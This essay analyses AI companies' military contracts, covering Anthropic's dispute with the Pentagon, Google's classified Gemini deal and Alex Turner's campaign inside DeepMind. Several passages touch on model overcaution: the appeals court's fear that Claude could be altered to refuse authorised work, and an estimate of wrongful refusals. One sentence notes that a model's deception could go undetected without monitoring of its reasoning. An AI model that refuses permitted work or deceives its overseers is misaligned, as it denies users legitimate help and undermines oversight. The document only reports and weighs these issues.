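Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has said the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In July 2018 Hassabis and his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,400 people signed it, as did DeepMind itself.

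Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* pointed out that the pledge left DeepMind free to do other work for the military. A signatory could build a Tiger Claw commander, which drafts orders for units but doesn't fire a weapon, without breaking it. DeepMind went further in October 2019, when David Silver told Kahn that its policy was never to help develop military applications of StarCraft research.

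In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and Google gave up the project. It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms.

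On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post that replaced those principles with a version that omitted the list. (The campaign group Stop Killer Robots dates the change to 5 February.) He argued that AI companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. In a later interview he said that the principles had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with deleting the prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots notes that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had already loosened their rules on military use in 2024.

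In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for a two-way exchange of information.

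### Anthropic refuses

The US military had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract barred using it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers accept "all lawful" uses and gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits.

Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline.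 It said the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*).

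On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive. The case was still open in November.

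Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Google signs

On 27 April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information, a technology publication, reported the change the next day. The full terms are classified. The military uses such networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

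Google's contract with the Pentagon reportedly states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But a source told The Information that Google has no veto over how the government uses the models (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*). Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

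Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies and remained committed to the two limits. In February, after an internal ethics review, it had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported.

Just before the news of the deal, more than 560 employees, a number that later passed 600, had signed a published letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). The letter argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harm only by rejecting all classified work. It had more signatures than a 2024 letter against military contracts at DeepMind, which 200 staff, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed (GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*). But it had less effect than the Maven petition. In May, DeepMind staff who wanted a union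 were discussing strikes in which they would stop working on Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the deal, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He judged that Google would ignore a large petition or the loss of 100 ordinary engineers, but not the loss of one irreplaceable person. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner had lunch with him in March.

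Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could delay a contract by ten days at most. Managers could overrule it, but any overruling would appear in an annual report to all AI staff. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. He left on 9 June without another job.

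Turner argues that Dean, Hassabis and the other signatories should explain how the deal fits their pledge, say that they no longer stand by it, or resign. They could answer that failing to forbid autonomous weapons is not the same as supporting them. Turner replies that Google chose not to know what the military does with its models, and that this does not remove its responsibility. He is persuasive that Google has a duty to find out, but he does not show that anyone has broken the pledge, since there is no public evidence that Gemini has been used in an autonomous weapon.

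Turner also infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain some binding limits. He acknowledges that this is a guess, and a threat could have failed. Dean left Google on 5 August, the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind. No public evidence links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the causes of unease at the laboratory included a fight over defence contracts, delayed models and other departures.

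### Refusing all military work

A company that promises to refuse all military work can easily tell whether it is keeping that promise, because it knows whether it has a military contract. Keeping the promise also stops it from helping with acts it would later regret, even if others might have helped instead.

The usual objection to refusing military work is that refusal changes nothing. This is nearly true for published methods, as DeepMind's policy on AlphaStar shows. A game researcher who turns down army money withholds expert help, which may matter a good deal to a small project, but the army can still read the paper. Researchers could publish less, but other fields would lose the methods too. Kahn's article lists drug research and weather forecasting among the possible uses of AlphaStar's methods.

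Finished language models are different, because the company can withhold the product itself. The Pentagon's search for a replacement is the best test so far of how much that matters. By 10 September, a little over six months after the break, it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Claude to rival models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the official in charge, said users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He had an interest in playing down the loss, but the speed of the change suggests that losing one supplier did little lasting harm.

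The effect of a refusal depends on how many other companies also refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model saves a planning staff 100 hours a week, the next three save 95, 93 and 90, and the fifth saves 60. If only the best supplier refuses, the staff loses five hours a week. If the top four refuse, it loses 40. Google's decision therefore mattered more after Anthropic's refusal than it would have before, and Turner thinks a second refusal would have encouraged the rest of the industry. He concedes that xAI would still have supplied its models.

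Refusing military work can also affect a company years later. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 after a protest. That reluctance did not last long enough to stop the deal.

### Accepting the work with binding limits

A company that sells to armed forces with limits hopes to help with missile defence or logistics while avoiding the worst uses. Whether it succeeds depends on how the limits work.

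Contract wording alone does little to limit how the government uses AI. The Pentagon's directive already requires "appropriate" human judgment, so a contract that asks for "appropriate human oversight" adds almost nothing, and the government decides what is appropriate. The term "lawful" has the same weakness. Turner gives the example of the US strikes on boats off Venezuela, which the Defense Department called legal although they had killed more than 150 people by February. He also argues that lawmakers wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind, so much of what the companies want to forbid may be legal.

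Even a firm prohibition is hard to enforce if no one can detect a breach. On an ordinary cloud service, the provider can scan requests for forbidden uses. Turner assumes that for classified work Google installs servers inside the military's own network, with no connection back to the company. A supplier without that connection would probably learn of a breach only from a leak. Turner adds that Anthropic's chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Outsiders know even less, and in July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about the limits in its contracts (Office of Senator Warren (2026)).

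Turner also thinks isolation could make deception by a model harder to detect. Developers look for it by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and a military data centre may have nobody trained to do this.

The remaining option is to build the limits into the model, which then refuses certain requests wherever it runs. But a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A request for the flight time between two points doesn't show whether the aircraft carries medicine or a bomb. Models can also refuse legitimate requests by mistake. If a model wrongly refused one in every 1,000, a headquarters that sent 5,000 legitimate requests a day would get five wrong refusals daily, perhaps during a battle. This is the reasonable fear behind the appeals court's ruling. According to documents obtained by The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model version with "minimal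 refusal rates".

A company can limit military use of its AI most effectively when it chooses its projects. Google could leave the drone-swarm contest because it knew what the Pentagon wanted to build. Once a general-purpose model is on a classified network, Google can't choose its uses in the same way. A company that wanted enforceable limits could sell tools for named tasks, such as fuel planning, and decline to sell unrestricted access. Or inspectors with security clearance could check how a general model is used and report breaches without revealing operations. Turner's review body would have sat inside Google, so it would have needed such inspectors to learn much. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and says Google could then have declined the deal.

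Legislation would bind every supplier equally, so no company would lose business by insisting on limits. Congress had made little progress by April. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" to guarantee that a person has time to think before an AI weapon fires, according to Axios. Five seconds is too short for a real check, since even the Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down the British Tornado had longer.

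### Supplying armies because rivals will

Hassabis defends military work by arguing that democracies must not fall behind authoritarian states. Turner's best reply is that even if democracies need military AI, it doesn't follow that a company must accept every lawful use, because it could allow some and refuse others.

Supporters have a better argument when they say that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to defend a country. The appeals court took a similar view when it held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job. A company that can switch off a tool during a war has a power that voters did not give it. But companies are ordinarily free to decline to sell in the first place, and governments can usually find another supplier. The Pentagon, which wants autonomous weapons, also sets most of the rules on them and can rewrite those rules.

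Whether military AI would save lives is harder to assess. In the US Army's simulations, its OpSim agent reduced friendly losses but COA-GPT's plans increased them, and neither experiment included civilians in its scoring. Better planning could also make governments more willing to fight. If it reduced deaths per operation by 20 per cent, total deaths would still rise once the number of operations grew by more than 25 per cent, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

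If competitors would supply the army anyway, a company's refusal makes little difference, but its participation also saves few lives. It can claim credit only for the lives saved because its model is better than a competitor's or has safeguards the competitor would have left out. A company that justifies military work by the lives it saves should therefore ask the army, as a condition of sale, to test its planner against the best alternative and to count the civilians killed as well as the soldiers.
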